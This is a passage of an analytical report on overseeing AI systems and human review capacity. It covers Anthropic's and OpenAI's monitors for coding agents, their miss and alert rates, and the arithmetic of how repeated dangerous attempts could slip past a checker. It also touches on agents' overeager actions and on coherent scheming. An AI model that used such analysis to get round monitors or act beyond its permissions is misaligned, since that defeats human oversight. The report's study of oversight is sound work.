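Most blocks don't interrupt anyone. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. In Anthropic's design, Claude Code stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In practice, false alarms cluster. If they occurred at random at a rate of 0.4%, any three consecutive actions would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of all being blocked by mistake. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the checker lacks information about the user's systems, and the remedy is to supply it.

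The limit also affects how many times an agent can attempt a dangerous plan. At a 17% miss rate, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time if misses were independent. Users can't lower the limit. If the agent is running unattended, there may be nobody to ask when it reaches the limit. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at that point, but by November it skipped the blocked action and kept working.

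OpenAI's reviewer for Codex shows how much human attention this kind of design can save. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of these denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

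The user would face three interruptions instead of 720. The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions. Claude Code's checker missed 17%, but Anthropic measured that rate on real actions, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which checker is better.

### What OpenAI's alert counts show

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use. This monitor works after the fact, so it can alert people but can't prevent an action. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's report on the account OpenAI published in March 2026, it monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these sessions were deliberate tests. No real session triggered the highest level, which covers rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

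If the total was 20 million, the monitor escalated one session in 20,000, or about seven a day. A small team could read that many carefully.

The ratio doesn't measure the miss rate or show how many of the alerts were real problems, because a monitor that picked 1,000 sessions at random would produce the same ratio. The deliberate tests could help measure the catch rate, but only together with a count of the tests that raised no alert.

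OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is some evidence that the monitor misses few cases, but employees report only what they notice, and they may also miss behaviour that is hard for a monitor to detect.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100 times as many transcripts in a week as OpenAI's monitor escalated in five months. The counts alone don't show whether OpenAI has fewer alerts because its agents behave better, because it sets a higher bar for an alert, or because its monitor misses more.

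### Tiers of AI reviewers in medicine

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) puts up to three tiers of AI reviewers between a medical case and a doctor. One AI system chooses the expert roles the case needs, such as pharmacist or cardiologist, and another assigns each role to a tier. The reviewers are general-purpose language models instructed to play these roles. There are at most three in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third.

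Each reviewer rates the case's risk, states its confidence in that rating, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. If any reviewer recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier unless that tier rejects it. The second tier accepted 85% of the escalations it received and the third accepted 70%. A final AI system then reads all the opinions and writes the assessment.

Letting any one reviewer escalate a case has the opposite effect from Claude Code's second stage. Each extra reviewer can only add escalations, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Misses fall by less if the reviewers share errors, as they may when they run on the same model. The next tier can then reject cases, which removes some false alarms but risks new misses.

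Kim and colleagues report that the system beat every alternative on four of five benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it led on these four:

| Test | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Triage decisions that match a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
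| Resistance to images meant to elicit unsafe advice | 90.3% | 89.2% |

Only the lead on triage clearly exceeds the variation reported for each score. On the remaining benchmark, which covers harmful medical requests, the paper defines lower scores as safer but treats higher scores as better, so those results are hard to interpret.

The tiers add little cost. With the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, a case cost about $0.0013 and took 19 seconds, compared with $0.0002 and four seconds for a single prompt. Doctors' time costs far more, so an extra AI tier would pay for itself if it saved even a few seconds of review per case.

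Removing the first tier harmed the results most, and removing the third harmed them least. The comparison is uneven because the first tier had three reviewers and the third had only one. It also used the benchmark with the unclear scoring. Still, it makes sense that the first tier matters most, because cases it settles never reach the later tiers. In a separate test, using the strongest models only in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. Anthropic protects its first stage more cheaply by deliberately making a fast check quick to flag cases.

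The final reviewer's confidence was typically higher when the system requested a human than when it didn't, so low confidence was not the main trigger. Most ratings with confidence above 0.90 were of high or critical risk. The confidence score measures how sure the reviewer is of its risk rating, and a reviewer that is sure a case is dangerous has good reason to request a doctor, although Kim and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive. A deferral rule based only on the chance of error would miss this reason to involve a human.

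The researchers also tested what doctors could add. Six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios, first deciding for themselves and then assessing the system's work. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The system got eight scenarios right on its own and 12 with the doctors' feedback, which corrected four answers, spoiled none and left eight wrong. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, four changes would still all go in the same direction one time in eight.

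## Experienced reviewers supervising less experienced ones

A checker cuts the number of cases that people must see, but somebody still has to decide the flagged ones. In the benefits example, 476 flags a day nearly fill the experts' time. The agency could hire first-tier reviewers, who are cheaper and easier to find, and have the experts supervise them in one of three ways:

- With escalation by request, first-tier reviewers settle the cases they can and pass up those they find hard.
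- With sample re-checking, experts also review some of the cases that the first tier has settled.
- With full sign-off, no decision takes effect until an expert approves it.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes all three in use in health care. In India, the chatbot ASHABot answers questions from community health workers with only several weeks of training, and forwards the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives. Some nurse practitioners work under a written agreement with a physician, who may audit their prescriptions or patient charts. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

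### How many reviewers one expert can support

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why organisations form such tiers. When it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem, it makes sense for most workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, add that experts can reuse the same knowledge as often as their time allows. Less knowledgeable colleagues free up that time by handling the routine work.

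A short formula from this theory gives the number of first-tier reviewers, n, that one expert can support:

n = 1 / (h × e)

Here e is the share of cases that reviewers escalate, and h is the time an expert spends on an escalated case, as a multiple of the time a first-tier reviewer spends on a case. In the time n reviewers handle one case each, they escalate n × e cases, which take the expert n × e × h times as long as one first-tier review. The expert has no time left when n × e × h reaches one.

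Suppose an expert needs half as long as a first-tier reviewer, perhaps because the reviewer has already gathered the evidence, and reviewers escalate 10% of cases. One expert can then support 20 reviewers. Re-checking adds to the expert's load, and full sign-off adds far more:

| Arrangement (h = 0.5) | Expert time per first-tier case | Reviewers per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers escalate 10% | 0.05 | 20 |
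| The same, and the expert re-checks a tenth of the rest | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| Reviewers escalate 30% | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Full sign-off | 0.5 | 2 |

Re-checking a tenth of the settled cases takes almost as much of the expert's time as handling all the escalations, because there are nine times as many settled cases. To support 10.5 reviewers with full sign-off, the expert would have to spend less than a fifth as long on each case, and would probably only skim it. These figures are upper limits, since they leave the expert no spare time for a busy day.

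The formula also shows that the savings from AI triage and a first tier don't simply multiply. Suppose first-tier reviewers see 1,000 claims and escalate 100. The agency then adds a checker that clears the 667 easiest claims, none of which the reviewers would have escalated. The reviewers now see 333 claims and still escalate 100, so the escalation rate rises from 10% to 30%. The agency needs a third as many first-tier reviewers but just as many experts. Triage saves expert time in a tiered arrangement only if it removes cases that would have reached an expert.

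### Errors that nobody escalates

The formula counts cases, not errors. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's account, workers ask for help whenever they need it, which assumes that they know when they need it. A reviewer who has misunderstood a benefit rule will apply it wrongly and see no reason to ask. Escalation by request misses this kind of error for the same reason that deferral misses an AI system's confident errors.

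Suppose the agency's first tier handles the 476 flagged claims, of which 80 are wrong. The reviewers correct 56 of the wrong ones, are unsure about 8 and confidently approve the other 16. They escalate 48 claims to the experts, including the 8 but none of the 16, so those 16 errors take effect however carefully the experts work.

Re-checking a tenth of the 428 settled claims would catch only one or two of the 16 errors. It is more useful for showing how often the first tier is wrong. Over 20 working days, the experts would re-check about 860 claims and find about 32 errors, enough to estimate the error rate and notice if many come from the same misunderstood rule. The agency could then correct the misunderstanding, which would prevent more errors than the re-checks themselves catch.

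Confidence can also be a poor guide to who needs supervision. In a study by Vedadi and colleagues, early-career physicians were usually more confident in their diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but independent raters did not find the physicians' work more complete. If everyone had escalated only when unsure, the physicians would probably have escalated less often without needing less help.

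### One approval or two

When two people review the same case, the result depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* for organisations that choose among good and bad projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both levels approve it. In a polyarchy, either of two people can approve it alone.

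Their shorter paper, *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), gives the formulas. If each of two reviewers approves a project of a given quality with probability p, both approve it with probability p², and at least one approves it with probability p(2 − p). This assumes that the reviewers err independently.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of the AI's right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the 476 flagged claims. Under each rule, approval means the AI's decision takes effect.

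| Rule | Right decisions approved | Wrong decisions approved | Right decisions blocked (of 396) | Wrong decisions let through (of 80) | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | 75 | 3 | 372 |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% | 4 | 29 | 104 |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% | 11 | 8 | 573 |

Requiring both approvals stops 13 more wrong decisions than a single reviewer would, but it also blocks 36 more right ones, or nearly three for each error stopped. That may be acceptable. Without a checker, the same rule applied to all 10,000 daily decisions would stop 16 more errors but block 891 more right decisions, or 56 for each error stopped. A second approval therefore makes much more sense after triage has concentrated the errors.

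A supervisor who sees only one kind of verdict can correct only one kind of mistake, as with the second stage of Claude Code's checker. An expert who reviews only the first tier's approvals can catch errors it let through but can't release decisions it wrongly blocked. The reverse is true for an expert who hears only appeals against blocked decisions.

A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer, but it needs more than twice as many reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh this kind of gain against the cost of evaluation to find the best committee size and required level of consensus.

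An agency short of experts could instead have two first-tier reviewers decide each flagged claim separately, and have an expert settle only the claims on which they disagree. At the rates above, they would disagree on about 97 claims, including 26 of the 80 wrong ones. If experts caught 90% of the errors they saw, about 6 wrong decisions would take effect. When experts reviewed every flagged claim themselves, 8 wrong decisions took effect, and the experts did five times as many reviews.

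This works without either reviewer having to doubt their own judgement, so it partly fixes the flaw in escalation by request. But it depends heavily on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If they always made the same ones, they would never disagree, and 16 wrong decisions would get through. Reviewers with the same training will probably share some mistakes, and each may take less care because the other is also checking.

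### A two-person rule in law

Under the amended text of the EU's AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation that uses certain biometric systems to identify people remotely, for instance from camera images, may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, though neither person has to be senior to the other. If each of them confirmed 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, only 4% of false matches would lead to action. Requiring them to verify the match "separately" helps make their errors independent, but two people who compare the same pair of photographs may be fooled by the same resemblance. The rule also does nothing for people the system fails to recognise, because there is no match to verify.

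The requirement has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum systems where applying it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check from some of the cases where an error does the most harm.

The rule is not yet in force. This year's amendments to the Act postponed the requirements for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a Future of Privacy Forum timeline (2026).

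### A test of full sign-off in medicine

Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested full sign-off with three kinds of first tier. Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios and described their symptoms by text chat. They went through each scenario three times, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with guardrailed-AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

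Each consultation had two stages:

1. The interviewer took the patient's history without giving any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. For the AI system, a separate component screened every reply for such advice and rewrote it if necessary. The interviewer then wrote a structured note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.
2. An experienced physician, who didn't know which kind of interviewer had written the note, read it alongside the full transcript. The physician could edit everything except the transcript, and then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

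The 20 supervising physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, compared with 4.5 years for the physicians who did interviews, 8 for the nurse practitioners and 6 for the physician assistants. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

| Result | AI system | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
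| Correct diagnosis ranked first, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The AI system gave the supervisors the best material to work from, but this doesn't show that it is a better clinician than the people in the study, who had no training in this unusual format. Physicians in particular learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions, and they normally share it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a measure of ordinary practice.

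Supervising the AI took slightly longer than supervising people, probably because its notes were longer. It still took about 40% less time than a physician needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study of AMIE. In the leverage formula, this means the supervisor reviews every case in 0.6 of the time a consultation would take, so one physician could cover 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as many patients. This estimate is rough because the consultation and review times come from separate studies.

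The gain is also modest compared with the 20 reviewers per expert that escalation by request might allow, and it depends on the first tier being an AI system. If a nurse practitioner did the interview, the clinic would save the physician's time but use more of the nurse practitioner's.

The supervisors judged that about 40% of the sections in the notes and messages needed a change that probably mattered clinically. They added tests, told patients to seek more urgent care, removed invented details and shortened the AI's long notes. In one case, the AI had left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Invented or misremembered details were about as common in the human notes as in the AI's. Interviews and a review of the edits suggested that supervisors consistently corrected them. Having the transcript next to the note probably helped.

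The edits did not reliably improve the consultations, though. For the AI's cases, the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. They also tended to worsen the AI's choice of tests but improve its recommendations for follow-up. The independent raters thought supervisors had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43% of cases.

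Several things may explain this. The AI's diagnoses started out better, so edits could worsen them more than improve them. The supervisors had no training in the task, and the raters may have disagreed with them about what good care required. Some supervisors also wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software didn't allow.

Given the deferral rule, another possible explanation is that the supervisors were no more likely to be right than the AI. Twelve years of experience doesn't guarantee that a supervisor has better judgement than a system that ranks the correct diagnosis first in 82% of cases. The study didn't measure how well the supervisors would have done alone, so we can't tell whether this explanation is correct. Today's models are much stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it's more likely that supervisors would do better to concentrate on particular weaknesses, such as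 invented details and follow-up, than to rework the whole note.

Full sign-off could still help by catching rare disasters. If the AI made a dangerous error in 1% of consultations, a study of 60 consultations would have a 55% chance of containing no such error. Full sign-off also keeps a licensed physician accountable for the advice, which was one of its purposes in this design. Both are good reasons to keep it for high-stakes decisions, but an organisation that wants it to improve ordinary decisions should compare the quality of those decisions before and after the experts' edits.

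### When supervision adds work

Academic peer review shows how supervision changes the total amount of human work. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose that nobody's judgement of a paper should influence the decision until someone else has checked it. They compare the human work under three arrangements, where F is the time for a full review and S is the time to check one:

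| Arrangement | Human work per paper | If S is half of F |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers, no supervision | 4F | 4F |
| Four reviewers, each with a human supervisor | 4F + 4S | 6F |
| Two reviewers supervised by AI, and one AI review supervised by two people | 2F + 2S | 3F |

Supervising every human review adds work, however quick the checks are. In the arrangement with AI, the AI replaces two of the four human reviewers, so it saves work as long as a check takes less time than a full review. Similarly, adding supervisors at a benefits agency can shift work from experts to cheaper staff or improve the decisions, but it reduces total human work only if something else takes over part of the reviewing.

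This saving makes the judgements less independent. All three arrangements produce four judgements of each paper, but in the arrangement with AI, two of them are based on the same AI-written review. Wang and colleagues tried a shared AI review on a single paper, which had originally received scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four people who scored it from a review by ChatGPT 5.1 gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared review may have made the scores more similar, so the narrower range does not necessarily mean they are more reliable.

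All four people found supervising easier than ordinary reviewing, which is some evidence that S is smaller than F, though nobody reported how long it took. Two of them never opened the paper, which is presumably part of why they found the work easier. It also meant they could not have noticed anything important that the AI's review had left out. The experienced academic who made the final recommendation found the job neither easier nor harder than usual.

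### When an algorithm decides what managers check

The UK's visa service used supervision on a much larger scale. From 2015, the Home Office used an algorithm called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk. An officer then decided whether to grant the visa. According to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), managers validated any proposed decision that went against the colour. An officer needed a manager's agreement to refuse a green application, but granting it didn't trigger that check.

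The colour also affected how much time officers had for each application. At the Croydon centre, the Home Office expected a fully trained officer to decide 22.5 red visitor applications a day, 27 amber ones or 54 green ones. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that is 20 minutes for a red application and just over 8 for a green one. In Manila, the target for green applications was 84.6 a day, or about 5 minutes each.

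Bolt, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. He was less sure that they considered every green one on its merits. Croydon granted 99.5% of green applications, and the service had little capacity for quality checks. A rate that high could mean that the tool was very good at finding safe applications or that officers had stopped looking for problems, and nobody could tell which without re-checking a random sample of green grants.

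Sending managers the cases where an officer and an algorithm disagree resembles having an expert settle disagreements between two reviewers. It would work well if the officer and the algorithm reached their views separately. Here the officer saw the algorithm's colour rating first, had less time to question a green rating and had to take an extra step to depart from it. Agreement was therefore weak evidence that a decision was right, but decisions on which the two agreed did not need the manager's validation.

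The managers' own figures don't resolve this. In the first ten months of 2018, they reviewed 12.9% of Croydon's decisions and overturned 2.1% of those. The low overturn rate might mean officers made few mistakes or managers rarely disagreed with them, and it is weak evidence about the 229,000 decisions that no manager reviewed. In Warsaw, the overturn rate went from 3% in 2016 to 61% in 2017 and back down to 4% in 2018, which is hard to explain by the quality of officers' decisions alone.

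Mistaken ratings could also have reinforced themselves if the colours influenced officers' decisions and those decisions fed into later ratings. The Home Office said in its formal response that the tool used a list of nationalities, among other criteria, to pick applications for greater scrutiny. A senior manager told Bolt that the centres also relied on data about past outcomes.

The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove, as the immigration news service EIN reported. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* examined its replacement, which rates how complex an application is and sends it to a suitable grade of officer. Inspectors found the routing generally accurate. The rating helps keep hard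 cases away from junior staff without waiting for them to ask for help. Because it doesn't directly suggest whether to grant or refuse, it also gives officers less of a recommendation to defer to.

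## When flagged cases arrive faster than experts can review them

In the benefits example, the checker flags 476 claims a day and the experts can review 500. That looks like a safe margin, but flags arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others, so claims sometimes have to wait. How long they wait depends mainly on three quantities:

- The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach the experts each day, here 476.
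- The service rate is the number the experts can review each day, here 500.
- Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, here 95%.

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and a single reviewer takes them in order, with review times that vary randomly around an average. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

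For the agency, this is 1/24 of a working day, or 20 minutes in an eight-hour day. The formula treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer, so the true figure would be a few minutes longer.

Now suppose the checker's false alarm rate creeps up:

| False alarm rate | Flags a day | Utilisation | Mean time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 476 | 95.2% | 20 minutes |
| 4.1% | 486 | 97.2% | 34 minutes |
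| 4.2% | 496 | 99.2% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 4.3% | 506 | 101.1% | Grows without limit |

At a false alarm rate of 4.3%, about six more claims arrive each day than the experts can review. The agency might not notice for months, since the backlog would take a year to reach about 1,400 claims, or three days' work. At 5%, the backlog would reach that size in four weeks.

### Why small changes matter so much

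Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a more general formula for the time a case waits before its review starts:

waiting time = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here ρ is utilisation, s is the average time the team takes per case, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean).

The jump in the table comes from the first factor, which is 1 at 50% utilisation, 3 at 75%, about 20 at 95.2% and 118 at 99.2%. When the false alarm rate rises from 4% to 4.2%, the number of flags rises by only 4%, but spare capacity falls from 24 reviews a day to 4, and the wait becomes six times as long.

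Waiting time also depends on how much review times vary. If nine in ten reviews took 3 minutes and the tenth took 33, the average would still be 6 minutes, but claims would wait more than three times as long as if every review took 6 minutes.

The 476 reviews take 47.6 of the experts' 50 hours, which leaves the agency a margin of 2.4 hours. About 5% more claims would use that up, as would a rise in the AI's error rate from 1% to just over 1.3%. Errors that escape review can also come back as appeals, and five of those a day, at half an hour each, would overload the experts. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that however fast AI produces drafts, it relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its output and repairing its errors takes less human time than doing the work by hand.

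### What organisations do about a backlog

An agency with 506 flags a day could drop 30 and get back to 476 by raising the checker's threshold, so that it flags only the more suspicious decisions. If the checker's ranking were no better than chance, those 30 would include about five of the 80 errors, and the experts would catch 68 errors a day instead of 72, though fewer would be lost with a good ranking.

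It could instead shorten each review by about 20 seconds. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before. If experts catch 90% of errors in six minutes and would eventually catch them all, their formula gives a catch rate of 88.5% for the shorter reviews, or about one more missed error a day. Halving the review time would cut the catch rate to 68%. The formula ignores the time an expert needs to open and understand a file, so it probably overestimates the catch rate for very short reviews. In their model, it is rational for overloaded reviewers to check fewer cases and to check each one less carefully.

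Under a time limit, claims go through if nobody has reviewed them by a deadline. About six claims a day would reach the deadline, and only about one of them would be wrong. So few errors get through because the overload is small. At a false alarm rate of 8%, 34 of the 80 errors would take effect without review. While the overload lasts, waiting times for all the other claims also rise towards the limit.

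*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the opposite default. If no one can review an action while it is still reversible, the system denies it. This lets no extra errors through, but most flags are false alarms, so most of the actions it blocks would have been fine.

Finally, the agency could slow the AI down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation must delay the AI's work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The agency would need to cut the AI's output from 10,000 decisions a day to about 9,400. Slowing the AI doesn't raise the miss rate, and it suits coding agents whose tasks can wait. At a benefits agency, people would keep applying, so new applications would wait for the AI instead of flagged cases waiting for the experts.

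### Making deferral depend on the queue

The basic deferral rule sends a case to an expert when the expected benefit of review exceeds a fixed threshold. When experts have a queue, each extra case also delays the cases behind it, so a review must offer more benefit to be worthwhile as the backlog grows. A fixed threshold ignores the backlog, so it sends too many cases on busy days and leaves experts idle on quiet ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also finds that safety is highest when only some cases are escalated, because reviewers tire.

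An early method limits how many cases each expert receives. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divide the cases into batches, such as a day's work. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about each case, and another does the same for each expert. A solver then looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps every expert within their limit. The organisation must know these limits in advance, but the method needs only one expert's past answer for each training case.

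Alves and colleagues tested it on synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It clearly beat the alternatives in five of six scenarios and cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The AI and each analyst had to take roughly a tenth of the flagged cases, so the tests show the value of choosing who gets which case, but not how many cases to send to people. The tests also didn't let cases wait from one batch to the next.

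*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) replaces the solver with a penalty for each person or AI model. The penalty rises when that person or model receives more than its share of cases and falls when it receives less. Each new case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus penalty. This method assigns cases as they arrive instead of in batches, but it controls only long-run shares, so a sudden surge can still cause a backlog.

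In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model the queue of posts waiting for human review. Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, so humans could not review nearly all posts. Their method is designed to minimise the harm from bad posts that stay up and good posts that come down. It sends a post to review if the expected loss from relying on the AI, over the time people will view the post, outweighs the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, a post therefore needs a higher expected loss to be sent to review. Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviewers always judge a post correctly.

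In one simulation, review capacity fell from nine units to two for a fifth of the time. The method's losses stayed close to those of a benchmark given the arrival rates and staffing in advance. Rules that ignored the queue of waiting cases did much worse, even one that adjusted to every change in arrivals and staffing.

Another simulation showed that a congested queue can keep an AI from learning which posts are harmful, since it learns only from posts that people review. Under a standard learning method, reviewers never saw a type of post that was harmful 95% of the time, because another type always had a longer queue, so the AI never learned to remove those posts. Lykouris and Weng fix this by reserving one priority place in the queue for a post whose review would teach the AI something.

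*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, applies similar ideas to language models. Its method minimises the total penalty for wrong answers, expert reviews and the time cases spend waiting. In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. If experts were always available, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right, but in the tests experts finished a review in only 35% of rounds. The paper's formulas then put the threshold for deferring in the final round at 69% with an empty queue, 35% with four cases waiting and 9% with seven. With eight waiting, the queue is full and the AI has to answer.

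The AI's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, so the system starts with pessimistic estimates and defers more cases to experts. An optimistic estimate would prevent the reviews needed to correct it. Like Lykouris and Weng, the researchers assume that experts are always right.

The tests used two small Qwen models on two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions, with 100,000 queries per run. A variant of the method had the lowest costs in all six combinations of model and question set. On the maths problems, a simpler rule that trusted the AI's confidence score without correcting it was often competitive with the standard version. On the medical questions, the simpler rule's excess cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best variant. The larger model was right only 79% of the time on these questions even when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. Accounting for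 the queue therefore helps little if the confidence score is unreliable and nobody corrects it.

All of these methods can change which errors are risked when experts are busy, but none can eliminate the risk. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, examine the worst case, in which the AI becomes less reliable while the queue is already long. Their optimal threshold sends fewer cases to experts as the backlog grows, but more as the AI gets worse. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold can both maintain safety standards and keep the queue finite. Their model optimistically assumes that the organisation can see immediately when the AI becomes less reliable.

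### Whether hiring can keep up

Hiring more experts is the obvious remedy for a persistent backlog. Naito argues that it can't work for long in fields where anyone can submit material, because AI lets submissions grow by a percentage each year while hiring adds a roughly constant number of reviewers. If load grows at a rate g and capacity grows by a fixed fraction a of its original level, the load exceeds capacity after t years, where

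(1 + g)^t = k × (1 + a × t)

and k is the initial capacity divided by the initial load. A patent office with the same 5% margin as the benefits agency would be overloaded in about ten weeks if its load grew by 30% a year. Adding 10% of the original staff each year would stretch this to just under four months. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would buy only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles whatever time is left, so Naito favours limits on growth.

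There is some evidence of such surges. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting, but one month of data doesn't establish a trend.

Naito's proposal is to put a price on review without judging the content of a submission:

1. Each verified person may make a limited number of ordinary submissions in each period.
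2. A score estimates how much work a submission will need from things that anyone can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references.
3. Submissions with a high score, or beyond the person's allowance, cost extra.
4. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, and unfinished cases wait for the next period.

Applicants have to wait rather than pay a fee, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others. In Naito's example, someone whose submission scores eight times the threshold must wait 16 hours at an office that checks their identity. Naito offers this only to show that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend it as it stands, partly because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

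In simulations with assumed growth rates, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. That advantage usually disappeared if applicants learned to game the score within about six years, and Naito thinks AI might let them do so in one or two. The limit on submissions is more robust than the score. Even with both, some work would still have to be turned away or delayed. In the median run, half of the demand exceeded capacity by year ten.

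The best reply is that review capacity can compound too. In Naito's own equations, there is no overload if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load. People don't have to provide all of that growth. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates the share of checking that machines can scale up from the share that needs people. If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the organisation checks 60% of its output. To keep the human workload constant while output grows by 30% a year, the share that needs people must shrink by 23% a year.

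In the benefits example, halving the checker's false alarm rate to 2% would cut the flags to 278 per 10,000 decisions, so the same experts could cover nearly 18,000 decisions a day. A perfect checker would flag only the 100 real errors, and the experts could cover 50,000 decisions a day. Growing 30% a year, the AI's output would reach that level in about six years. After that, the AI would have to make fewer errors per decision, or correct more of them without a person.

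Naito rightly objects that an AI checker needs checking itself, but the human work of checking it needn't grow with the number of decisions. A random sample of 1,000 cleared cases estimates the share that are wrong about as precisely for 10 million decisions as for 10,000. His stronger objection is that the number of harmful errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

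So the argument depends on whether automated checking and AI accuracy improve faster than output grows. This will differ between fields, and Naito doesn't estimate either rate from data. Organisations may deploy unchecked work before the answer is known. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies come under economic pressure to do this as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification.

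## How reviewing affects the reviewers' attention and skill

In the queueing models, an expert's catch rate can depend on the time spent on a case, but not on how many cases the expert has already reviewed. An expert who has approved 50 decisions in a row may look less carefully at the next one, and after years of checking AI decisions may lose the ability to make such decisions unaided. Both changes lower the catch rate, and an agency that counts only completed reviews won't detect either change.

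### Attention during a session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people check a coding agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In a test environment, the agent asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

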